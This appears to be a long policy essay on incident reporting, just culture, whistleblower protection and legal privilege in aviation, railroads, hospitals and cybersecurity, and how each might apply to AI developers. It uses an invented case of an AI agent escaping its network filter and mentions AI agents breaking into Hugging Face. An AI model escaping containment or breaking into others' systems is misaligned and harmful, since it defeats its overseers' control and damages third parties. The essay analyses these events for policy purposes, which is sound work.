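On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, NASA's reporting programme began after an investigation revealed how little information the industry shared.

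The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started the programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would be more open with somebody else, and the space agency NASA agreed to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form. An identity strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
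2. NASA looks for crimes and accidents. It passes these on with the names attached, crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the FAA receiving both.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It may contact the person with questions first.
4. NASA removes any details that could identify the people involved and shares the lessons with the FAA, the industry and the public.

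NASA cannot reveal a name it no longer has, and the returned strip lets the pilot prove that she reported. If the FAA learns of her violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
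- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A separate regulation prohibits the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. The pilot therefore has a restriction on the use of her report and limited immunity for her conduct, but neither protects her from a private lawsuit.

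In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes how he once reported himself to NASA for clipping the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, so he thought he was cleared to enter. He trusted NASA because it had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA also bars its reporting system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

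The waiver covers only the person named on the strip. *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) reports that some captains had tried to file for their first officers as well. Requiring separate reports gives NASA more than one account of the same event.

### What two million reports can show

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now gives figures of more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

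The growth in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 pilots make a certain mistake one year and 10% report it, and the next year 800 make it and 20% report it. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though the mistake has become less common.

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the database probably contains too many violations that the FAA might have detected and too few that nobody else could have noticed. The database can reveal a hazard, such as a confusing radio phrase, and help researchers understand how it arises, but it cannot show how often the hazard occurs.

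### Just culture in European law

Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report, while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. The EU wrote it into aviation law in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The UK kept the regulation after Brexit.

Reporting to NASA is voluntary, but the EU regulation requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that may pose a significant safety risk. They have 72 hours to do so, and their employer normally has another 72 hours to inform the authority. In return, the regulation protects them in several ways:

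- Authorities and employers may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability.
- The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the law that it discovered only through a report, unless national criminal law requires otherwise.
- An employer may not penalise the person who reported, or anyone else named in the report, on the basis of that report.

The limit on employers goes further than the American waiver, which binds only the FAA. An employee loses these protections for wilful misconduct, or for a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

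### A hard case from AI engineering

Suppose the developer in the invented case requires engineers to file a change request, with an expiry date, before they loosen the network filter. Approval takes two days, so most of the team skips the request. In May an engineer with a deadline loosens the filter without one. She means to restore it that evening but forgets. She has never heard about the March near miss. After the June escape she tells the investigators what she did.

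Forgetting was an honest error, but she skipped the request deliberately. If an AI law copied the FAA's condition that a violation be inadvertent, her own report could disqualify her from protection. Under the EU test she would probably keep it, because the risk was not obvious to someone who did not know about March. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. Most of her colleagues had, so the company would prevent more escapes by speeding up approvals than by dismissing her.

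The answer would be different if a colleague had shown her the March message and reminded her a week later that the filter was still open, and she had left it open because her test was going well. She would have known about the danger and chosen to ignore it, which comes close to gross negligence. A good record of near misses therefore makes it harder for engineers to call the next failure an honest mistake.

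Deciding who should judge her is also difficult. If her manager had told the team to skip change requests until the product launch, he would have an interest in blaming her. The EU regulation requires employers to consult staff representatives before adopting their just culture rules, and each country must name a body that employees can complain to. If an AI company let the manager decide, engineers would soon stop volunteering information.

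### What happened when railroads tried it

American railroads provide some of the best evidence on whether protecting people who report prevents accidents. Railroads commonly disciplined workers for breaking safety rules, and under a 1908 federal law injured workers must prove the railroad was negligent to get compensation, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration began testing a confidential system for reporting "close calls", which are near misses and other unsafe events or conditions.

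Workers sent reports to an outside federal agency, first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA, and the agency removed identifying details. A team of managers, union members and a federal inspector then looked for causes and recommended repairs. Workers who reported were protected from discipline for many rule violations, and the government waived rules that would have required railroads to suspend some of these workers.

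*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) studied two freight and two passenger railroads for five years each. It combined interviews, surveys and company accident records, and concealed which railroad was which.

| Site | Change in derailments | Compared with | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | Those caused by human error fell 41% per car moved | A similar site at the same railroad, with no significant change | Later withdrew |
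| 2 (passenger) | Those caused by damaged switches were 30% lower | Months before the system began or without a report of a damaged switch | Stayed |
| 3 (passenger) | Yard derailments fell 20%, which was not statistically significant | The years before the system began | Stayed |
| 4 (freight) | Those caused by human error fell 41%, which was not statistically significant | Parts of the same railroad outside the system, where they fell 39% | Withdrew |

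Site 1 provides the strongest evidence because a similar site did not improve. Human-error derailments at Site 4 fell by the same percentage, but they fell almost as much where the system did not operate, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that the system had no effect at that site. The results from Sites 2 and 3 would be more convincing with a similar comparison.

People interviewed at Site 2 explained how protection could have prevented accidents. When a train ran through a wrongly set switch and damaged it, crews had sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves instead of telling a manager. A bad repair could derail the next train. Once crews could report the damage without being disciplined, managers could have the switch repaired properly.

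The number of reports is a poor measure of success. Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but many contained little detail. Workers there distrusted management and seemed to file mainly to avoid discipline. The share who said they were willing to report fell from 82% to 62%, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%.

The study was more likely to produce a favourable result because the railroads volunteered and the researchers chose different measures for each site, partly by asking staff where they had seen improvement. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, but the researchers found no reliable way to measure whether it had declined.

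Later evidence is weaker. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railroads sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently, and that other safety measures could explain the difference. By May 2024 the number of reports had not returned to its 2018 peak, although more railroads had joined.

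Trust has remained hard to establish. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that workers at a large freight railroad doubted that their reports would stay confidential and that they would be protected from discipline. The trial was originally planned to last only 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Workers might similarly distrust a just culture policy that an AI developer announced after a public scandal.

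### Why AI developers cannot simply copy aviation

A pilot can lose her licence and with it her income, but AI engineers do not need a licence, and the company bears most of the legal risk from an incident. A waiver from a regulator would therefore offer an engineer very little. She is more likely to fear losing her job, being passed over for promotion or having to testify.

A waiver offered to the company may also be worth too little to encourage reporting. Its value is roughly q × S, where q is the chance that the regulator would otherwise discover the violation and S is the cost of the penalty. As a hypothetical example, if a pilot faces a 20% chance of discovery and a suspension that would cost her $15,000, the waiver is worth $3,000 to her, and the report takes an hour to file. If an AI developer faces a $1 million fine for a violation that outsiders have only a 1% chance of discovering,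 the waiver is worth $10,000, far less than a lawsuit resulting from the report could cost.

A reader who commented on the CircleID article made a similar point. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report, whereas the public knew nothing about several AI incidents until developers disclosed them. He also doubted that legislators would give AI companies immunity. Regular outside inspections would raise q and so make a waiver more valuable.

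Anonymity is also harder to keep. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. A full description may include the agent's tools, permissions, memory, messages and connections to other agents. These details help engineers understand the failure, but a competitor could use them to guess which company built the agent.

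Concealing the engineer's identity from her own employer would be even harder, since perhaps three people knew about the filter change in May. Multer and colleagues found that smaller railroads had trouble protecting workers' identities. NASA held each railroad report for at least 30 days, partly to make it harder for managers to connect it to a particular shift. It added a faster warning for urgent hazards, but that can take up to five days, which could be too long if other developers were running agents with the same fault.

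A rule that stops employers from punishing AI engineers for reporting would therefore help them more than anonymity or a regulator's waiver. An AI company could write such a rule into its employment contracts without waiting for a statute. But the company would still bear the legal risk of what its engineers reported, so its managers might prefer not to hear it.

### Reporting against the employer's wishes

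Just culture depends on an employer that wants to know what went wrong. When an employer would rather keep a problem quiet, whistleblower law protects employees who report it. It usually forbids retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, and lets the employee sue.

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that these employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company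 and must send them monthly updates.

The June escape fell far short of a catastrophic risk as California defines it, but SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company had promised in its framework to investigate every escape and then ignored this one, it would have violated SB 53. An older state law, which covers all employees in California, would then protect any engineer who reported the violation to the government. Employees therefore have fewer violations to report when their company promises less in its framework.

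The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for reports. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate and to remind staff every year of their whistleblower policy. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, most reports for now are likely to concern general-purpose models.

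The UK has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general employment law protects workers who disclose a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and a company could not make them sign away these rights. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

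The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection, although its sponsors based it on a longer draft that did. Critics find the omission odd because the bill would let anyone report an incident to the Commerce Department confidentially. An engineer could use this channel, but if her employer found out, the bill would not stop it from dismissing her. The bill could also weaken the protection that California provides under SB 53. If it replaced the state's reporting duties, developers could no longer violate them, and their employees would lose one of the grounds on which SB 53 protects them.

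Whistleblower laws also do little for the engineer who loosened the filter. They stop a company from punishing her for reporting, but not for the mistake she reports. If the company dismissed her, it could argue that it did so because she had skipped the change request. EU aviation law would block that argument unless she had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but no American or European AI law would block it.

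## Protection for the safety analysis

Even if an engineer is protected from dismissal, a lawyer may still read her account of the loosened filter to a jury. Some laws therefore protect the written safety analysis but not the underlying facts. An injured person needs to know what happened and who knew about it, but has less need for the engineers' opinions about what should change. Engineers may be reluctant to write those opinions down if an opponent can quote them. However, facts and opinions are hard to separate in a root-cause analysis, since a finding that a team loosened the filter in May and forgot to restore it is both a fact and a criticism.

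### A privilege created by judges

Frank Bredice died in December 1966 at Doctors Hospital in Washington, D.C. In the malpractice suit that followed, the plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. The trial judge refused in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). Doctors held such meetings because the hospital's accrediting body wanted them to review deaths, infections and mistaken diagnoses at least once a month, and they expected their discussions to stay confidential. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising one another if the criticism could become evidence in a malpractice suit. He also thought later comments about the treatment were irrelevant.

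Lawyers call this the self-critical analysis privilege. The judge made it a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could overcome by showing extraordinary circumstances. He based his prediction that the meetings would stop on the lawyers' arguments and one doctor's testimony.

A widow made the opposing argument in *Gillman v. United States* the following year. Her husband had died almost immediately after the incident, and the defendant held all the evidence. She argued that statements taken soon after the event were likely to be the most accurate because memories fade. The judge thought both sides were right.

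The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the privilege to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring-line fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, and a jury found that it had not been negligent. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes.

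The court noted that other judges had generally required a company to show that the document came from a critical self-analysis, that the public had a strong interest in such information, and that disclosure would reduce its flow. The court added that the company must have expected to keep the document confidential and actually done so. It gave several reasons why routine safety reviews did not qualify:

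- Companies would carry on with the reviews anyway, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. Car manufacturers kept testing after Ford's internal documents helped to cost it millions in the Pinto case.
- The reviews are seldom truly confidential. The judges couldn't see the point of collecting information about hazards on a ship and then keeping it secret.
- It may be unfair to make a company hand over damaging assessments that the government forced it to write, but this company had reviewed its safety voluntarily.
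- Plaintiffs need the reviews to show what a company knew about a hazard and whether it told anyone to repair it.

The court distinguished these reviews from investigations after accidents. It thought fear of disclosure was more likely to make those investigations less candid, and it did not disagree with a Pennsylvania court that had protected the opinions and recommendations in Amtrak's accident report. Schwarcz and colleagues later found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where companies kept testing their defences before a breach but often avoided written reports after one. By this reasoning, a developer's routine tests of whether its agents can escape would not be protected, but its analysis of the June escape might be.

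A developer could not rely on that. *Dowling* did not decide whether the privilege exists for any kind of document. In *Spencer Savings Bank, SLA v. Excell Mortgage Corp.* (1997), a federal judge in New Jersey held that it does not exist in federal common law. In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect even a review of a prisoner's death. Some trial courts still apply the privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a ruling that protected a company's investigative files but not basic facts such as the date and place of the accident. But an engineer writing an analysis can't know which judge will later decide whether to protect it.

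### How the patient safety act works

Congress gave hospitals a more predictable rule in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike. The hospital records the treatment in the patient's chart. A separate team works out why the nurse confused the bottles and sends its analysis to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies errors from several health care providers and advises them on preventing more. The act protects the team's analysis but not the chart.

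The protected material is called "patient safety work product". Under § 299b–21 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a document qualifies if a health care provider prepares it for a patient safety organization and sends it there, and the document could help improve care. The definition explicitly includes root-cause analyses. It also covers the organization's own work and the deliberations within a provider's system for preparing these reports, and none of this material needs a lawyer's involvement to qualify.

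The health department keeps a list of approved patient safety organizations. Under § 299b–24, an organization's main activity must be improving patient safety, and it must employ qualified staff, including licensed medical professionals. It can't be a health insurer or part of one. Within each two-year period it must have contracts with more than one provider, which makes it harder for a hospital to create an organization just to hide its own records.

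Nobody can obtain patient safety work product through a subpoena, discovery or a freedom-of-information request. Courts, professional disciplinary bodies and agencies in rulemaking proceedings may not admit it as evidence. The protection usually survives when a hospital shares the analysis in a way the act permits. This is an important advantage over attorney-client privilege, which a company can lose by sharing a document with the people who would learn most from it.

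The act doesn't protect medical records, billing and discharge information, or other original records. It also doesn't protect information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its system for reporting to the organization, even if the hospital sends the organization a copy.

The act has exceptions for patient safety work product too:

- A judge may allow its use in a criminal case after examining it privately. The judge must find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case, and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.
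- A person may give it to the police if she reasonably believes that they need it to enforce criminal law.
- Anyone may disclose it if every provider identified in it agrees.
- Anyone may share a version that does not identify the providers, the patients or the people who reported the error.

A patient who can't prove her case without the analysis gets no exception. In this respect the act protects hospitals more than *Bredice* did.

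Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product in breach of the act faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, a maximum the government now adjusts for inflation. The act also forbids a hospital to dismiss an employee, or refuse her a promotion, because she reported information in good faith to a patient safety organization, or to the hospital so that it could be passed on to one. She can sue to get back her job and lost pay. But the act does not penalise a hospital for failing to investigate an error.

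### Records that another law requires

State law often requires hospitals to record an incident that they also want to study under the federal act. Courts have struggled to decide whether a record that serves both purposes is protected.

*Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) concerned a patient who died from complications of spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Horty Springer's *Tibbs v. Bunnell (Summary)* explains that a surgical nurse wrote a report later that day and filed it through the hospital's patient safety system. The doctors claimed that the federal act protected the report. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled against them because state rules required hospitals to keep incident reports.

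The doctors asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene. AQIPS (2015), an association that supports patient safety organizations, warned in a brief that the ruling would prevent hospitals from learning from one another's mistakes. The Court declined to hear the case. In 2016 the Kentucky court pointed out in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* that *Tibbs* was not a binding precedent, because a majority of its judges had agreed on the result but not on the reasons.

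The Kentucky court drew a clearer line in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025). Marietta Jones, a hospital patient, fell on her way to the bathroom and broke her hip. Her illness had affected her mental state, and she couldn't remember the fall. The hospital had an eight-page incident report and a 40-page root-cause analysis. The trial judge ordered it to hand over the report and the factual parts of the analysis, partly because Jones's medical record did not show how she fell.

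The Kentucky Supreme Court protected the whole analysis because the act covers entire documents, with no exception for facts. But it ordered the hospital to produce the incident report. A state regulation required hospitals to track incidents, and under the hospital's policy, nurses had to report a fall before their shift ended. The court added that Jones could learn the facts in other ways, such as by questioning witnesses under oath.

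Florida gives patients more access. Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017) explains that in 2004 voters added a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents" to the state constitution. The right covers other patients' incidents and near misses, which are incidents that "could have caused" an injury. In *Charles*, the Florida Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the federal act did not protect a hospital's incident reports. According to the passage quoted in Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*, the court reasoned that Florida law required the hospital to keep the reports and gave patients access to them.

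In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (2022), a lower Florida court protected a similar report. It treated the hospital's "safety event report" as patient safety work product and held that the federal act overrode the state constitution. The parties settled before the Florida Supreme Court decided the appeal. Doctors have generally wanted the broader protection. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* warns that hospitals may share less if plaintiffs can obtain what they send to patient safety organizations.

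These cases matter for AI because a reporting law can determine how much a later privilege protects. In *Dowling*, the court suggested that a company has a fairer claim to protection for an analysis that the government compelled it to write. The patient safety act does almost the reverse, because a hospital needs no extra encouragement to write what the law already requires. If Congress copied the act for AI, the privilege might not cover a root-cause analysis that another American law required. California requires only a short factual statement, so under such a privilege a developer could protect its full analysis but not the statement.

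The same copy could hide too much if no reporting law applied. Jones got the incident report because Kentucky required hospitals to track incidents. The June escape was not serious enough to fall under California's reporting law. A developer could therefore write its only full account for an AI safety organization and claim protection for all of it, including the facts. The claimant could still ask for the action log and question the engineers, but she would have to work out for herself which facts mattered.

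### What the inspector general found

In 2012 the health department's inspector general reported that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Staff hadn't thought they needed to report most of the missing events. Others were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Hospitals changed few policies in response to the reports they did receive.

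These figures show that a privilege alone would have left much of the problem unsolved, because a nurse who doesn't recognise an infection as a reportable event won't report it, however strong her legal protection. The patients were in hospital in October 2008, a month before the health department published the patient safety act's final rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), so the figures do not show that the act failed.

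The inspector general published a more favourable report on patient safety organizations in 2019. More than half of general hospitals worked with one, and nearly all of those found it valuable. About 80% of the participating hospitals said the organization's feedback had helped prevent future events, and 72% said it had helped them understand causes. Some hospitals did not join because they thought the work duplicated their other safety programmes, and uncertainty about the legal protection discouraged others.

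The report relied on hospitals' opinions and did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Hospitals that had chosen to join and pay for the service were also likely to think well of it. Learning across the country came slowly. The 2005 act called for a national network of databases, which did not publish its first data until 2019. A privilege can let hospitals share analyses, but someone still has to set a common format and combine them.

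### When an outsider writes the analysis

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and some accidents on roads, railways and water. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), no part of the board's report on an accident may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The rule keeps the board out of disputes about who should pay and lets the jury reach its own conclusion.

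The board's regulations distinguish this final report, which sets out the board's findings and the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports. Litigants can use the factual reports, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. Investigators may testify about facts they observed but may not give their opinion on the cause.

The board publishes both kinds of report, so the restriction doesn't stop anyone from learning from them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks. Every developer of self-driving cars could read these findings. In a lawsuit for damages, the victim's family couldn't have put them before a jury, but they could have hired an expert to examine the same facts and reach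 the same conclusions.

The rule does not protect a company's own analysis. It is one of several reasons companies cooperate. The board can subpoena evidence, and manufacturers and airlines want to take part in its investigations because they learn quickly what went wrong. The board generally keeps their lawyers and insurers, and people representing claimants, out of the investigations.

England protects much more of what investigators collect. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has had statutory powers since October 2023, looks for the causes of patient safety incidents without assigning blame. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it must keep "protected material" confidential. The term covers information, documents and equipment that it holds for an investigation and that are not already lawfully public. It may disclose this material in limited cases, for example to address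 a serious and continuing risk to patients.

Anyone else who wants the material must ask the High Court. A judge may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to current and future investigations and to safety improvements. The investigator publishes its final report, but a court generally cannot admit that report as evidence of liability unless the High Court allows it.

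The restriction on disclosure applies to the investigator, so a patient can still seek the hospital's own copies of its records. An engineer could speak more freely to an investigator under the English rule than under the American one, because the NTSB often publishes its witness interviews. But the English rule makes outside scrutiny harder, since readers cannot check the protected statements behind a finding. People may become less willing to speak if the investigator moves closer to a regulator. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended transferring the investigator's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take action against them.

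No equivalent body investigates AI incidents in general. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it agreed with them on which questions they would examine, what access they would have and what they could publish. A statutory investigator could decide these matters itself. Without that power, protection for its report would be less useful, because a company could still withhold the evidence the report depended on.

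### A privilege for incident response

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for material that companies produce while responding to a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer is involved. Companies would also have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis, and courts would restrict the use of evidence about repairs made after the attack. An investigator could then write a full report and give it to the company's engineers, who would no longer have to work around the lawyers' efforts to preserve privilege.

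The duty to disclose is essential to this proposal. Without it, the company could put damaging findings in the protected analysis, and the people it had harmed would gain nothing. The duty would also give plaintiffs and regulators some evidence even if the company lost interest in investigating once its lawyers had taken charge.

The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, proposed a different cybersecurity privilege in 2019. It would have protected opinions and evaluations prepared in anticipation of a threat or in response to one, unless an opponent had a substantial need for them. Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) raised several objections:

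- Courts have refined the existing privileges over decades but would have to interpret a new one from scratch. Their decisions might conflict and make companies less certain about what they can protect.
- Parties would argue about whether a document concerned a threat, and whether a sentence in it was an opinion or a fact.
- Companies could still claim the older privileges for the same document, which would give judges another point on which to disagree.
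- Companies in other industries face the same uncertainty about their investigations, so it makes little sense to help only one group.

The second objection is weaker against the privilege Schwarcz and colleagues propose. A company tests its network all the time and could describe almost any test as a response to a threat, but an actual attack gives the privilege a clearer starting point. *Dowling* offers some support for starting there, since the court thought investigations after an accident needed protection more than routine reviews did.

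The other objections still apply, and the duty to disclose analysis creates another problem. If a company must disclose its conclusion about the cause, an investigator may write that conclusion as cautiously as before. If it has to disclose only technical evidence, a claimant may receive thousands of pages of logs without an explanation. A law for AI would have to specify what the company must disclose. It could require the timeline, the settings of each safeguard that failed and any earlier event of the same kind, and leave the engineers' opinions and recommendations privileged.

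### How the five documents would fare

The following table applies each model to the invented case as if the model covered AI. "None" means that the model adds no protection, although another rule may protect the document.

| Document | Self-critical analysis privilege | Patient safety act | NTSB rule | English investigator | Incident-response privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | None | None, because it is an original record | None | Investigator's copy only | Probably subject to disclosure |
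| March message | None | None, because the engineer did not write it for a safety organization | None | Investigator's copy only | Uncertain |
| Timeline | None | None if written to manage the incident | None | Investigator's copy only | Facts probably subject to disclosure |
| Root-cause analysis | Opinions and recommendations, if the court accepts the privilege | All of it, if written for a safety organization and sent there | None for the company's analysis | Investigator's copy only | Mostly protected, except for any parts the law requires the company to disclose |
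| Memo to counsel | None | None | None | Investigator's copy only | Possibly, but attorney-client privilege already covers it |

The engineer's message about the March near miss is the hardest case for the incident-response privilege. She wrote it on the morning after the June escape, so the company could argue that she wrote it while responding to the incident. The privilege would then protect the best evidence that the company knew of the danger from disclosure. A duty to disclose earlier events of the same kind would close this gap, because the company would have to reveal the near miss even if it could withhold her message.

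The patient safety act would have created a similar problem if the engineers had behaved better. Suppose they had analysed the blocked attempt in March and sent their analysis to a safety organization, which warned other developers. This would have been much safer and might have prevented the June escape. But if the agent had escaped anyway, the claimant could not have used the analysis to prove that the company knew about the danger. She would have had to rely on the March action log, which the developer's systems were due to delete on 18 June.

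## Protection for information shared with government and competitors

If the developer in the invented case had analysed the March near miss, the analysis would have been most useful to people outside the company. Federal agencies could have warned the whole industry, and rival developers could have checked their own network filters. But an agency might also use the analysis to fine the company, a rival might use it to compete, and a plaintiff might try to get a copy from either. Two American cybersecurity laws reduce some of these risks, partly through use restrictions, which let an authority receive information but forbid certain uses of it.

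### The 2022 act on cyber incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The Moran bill would give AI incident reports much the same protection that this act gives cyber reports. Section 681e of Title 6 of the U.S. Code contains the main rules:

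- Federal agencies may use a report only for listed purposes. They may, for example, counter a cyber threat, respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, or prosecute a crime that arose from the incident.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate the company, or bring an enforcement action against it, with information obtained "solely" through the report. This limit doesn't bind an agency that lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Reports may also inform new cybersecurity regulations.
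- Nobody can obtain a report through the Freedom of Information Act or a state public-records law.
- Submitting a report does not waive attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade secret protection.
- Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report that the act requires. People can still sue over the incident itself.
- No court or regulator may admit a report as evidence or order its disclosure. The same goes for drafts and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. All other records remain open to discovery.
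- CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it passes on information from a report to infrastructure operators or the public.

The ban on use in court is strong but narrow. Suppose criminals break into the developer's servers, and three days later the company tells CISA that the intruders probably guessed a password. A week after that, its engineers discover that the intruders used an old account that nobody had closed. A plaintiff cannot show the jury the mistaken report or its drafts, but she can still obtain the server logs, the engineers' messages and the analysis that identified the old account, because the company had other reasons to create them. Attaching the analysis to the report would protect CISA's copy but not the company's original. The act therefore removes the danger that an honest guess made under a short deadline will later look like a cover-up, without hiding the facts.

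The limit on enforcement depends on the word "solely", so a regulator that learns about the break-in from a newspaper can investigate as usual. As with the Moran bill, it is less clear whether a regulator may demand a document it knows about only because of the report.

A company that fails to make a required report is worse off than one that reports, because CISA can subpoena the information and pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against the company.

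The reporting duty has not yet taken effect because it depends on a final rule from CISA. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* says CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026, then sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. Companies may also report incidents voluntarily, and the U.S. Code gives those reports the same protection.

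### The 2015 act on sharing threats

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that companies and the government could warn one another about attacks. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a new method of attack, and "defensive measures" against them. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the act allows. This protection covers only the sharing, so a company that loses its customers' data can still be sued over the loss.

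The act also lets competitors exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. It does not let them fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about "future competitive planning".

The privilege rule covers fewer exchanges. Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive privilege, but the act does not extend this protection to sharing between companies. The act also exempts shared indicators from public-records laws and bars governments from using them to regulate a company's "lawful activities". Unlike the 2022 act, it does not expressly ban discovery.

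Most of a root-cause analysis would fall outside the 2015 act. The method an intruder used to get past a filter counts as an indicator under the act, but the finding that a team loosened the filter in May and forgot about it does not, even though engineers at another company could learn more from that finding.

### AI incidents without an attacker

Neither act requires a human attacker. Under the 2022 act, as the National Law Review article quotes it, a cyber incident is an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. The 2015 act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security of a system or its information. An AI agent that breaks into a computer could meet both definitions. An agent that misbehaves without breaching anyone's security probably meets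 neither, as the following reading of the two acts suggests:

| Event | 2022 act | 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a developer's model weights | Covered | Covers the criminals' methods |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably covered, but Hugging Face is the company that suffered the incident | Probably covers the agents' methods |
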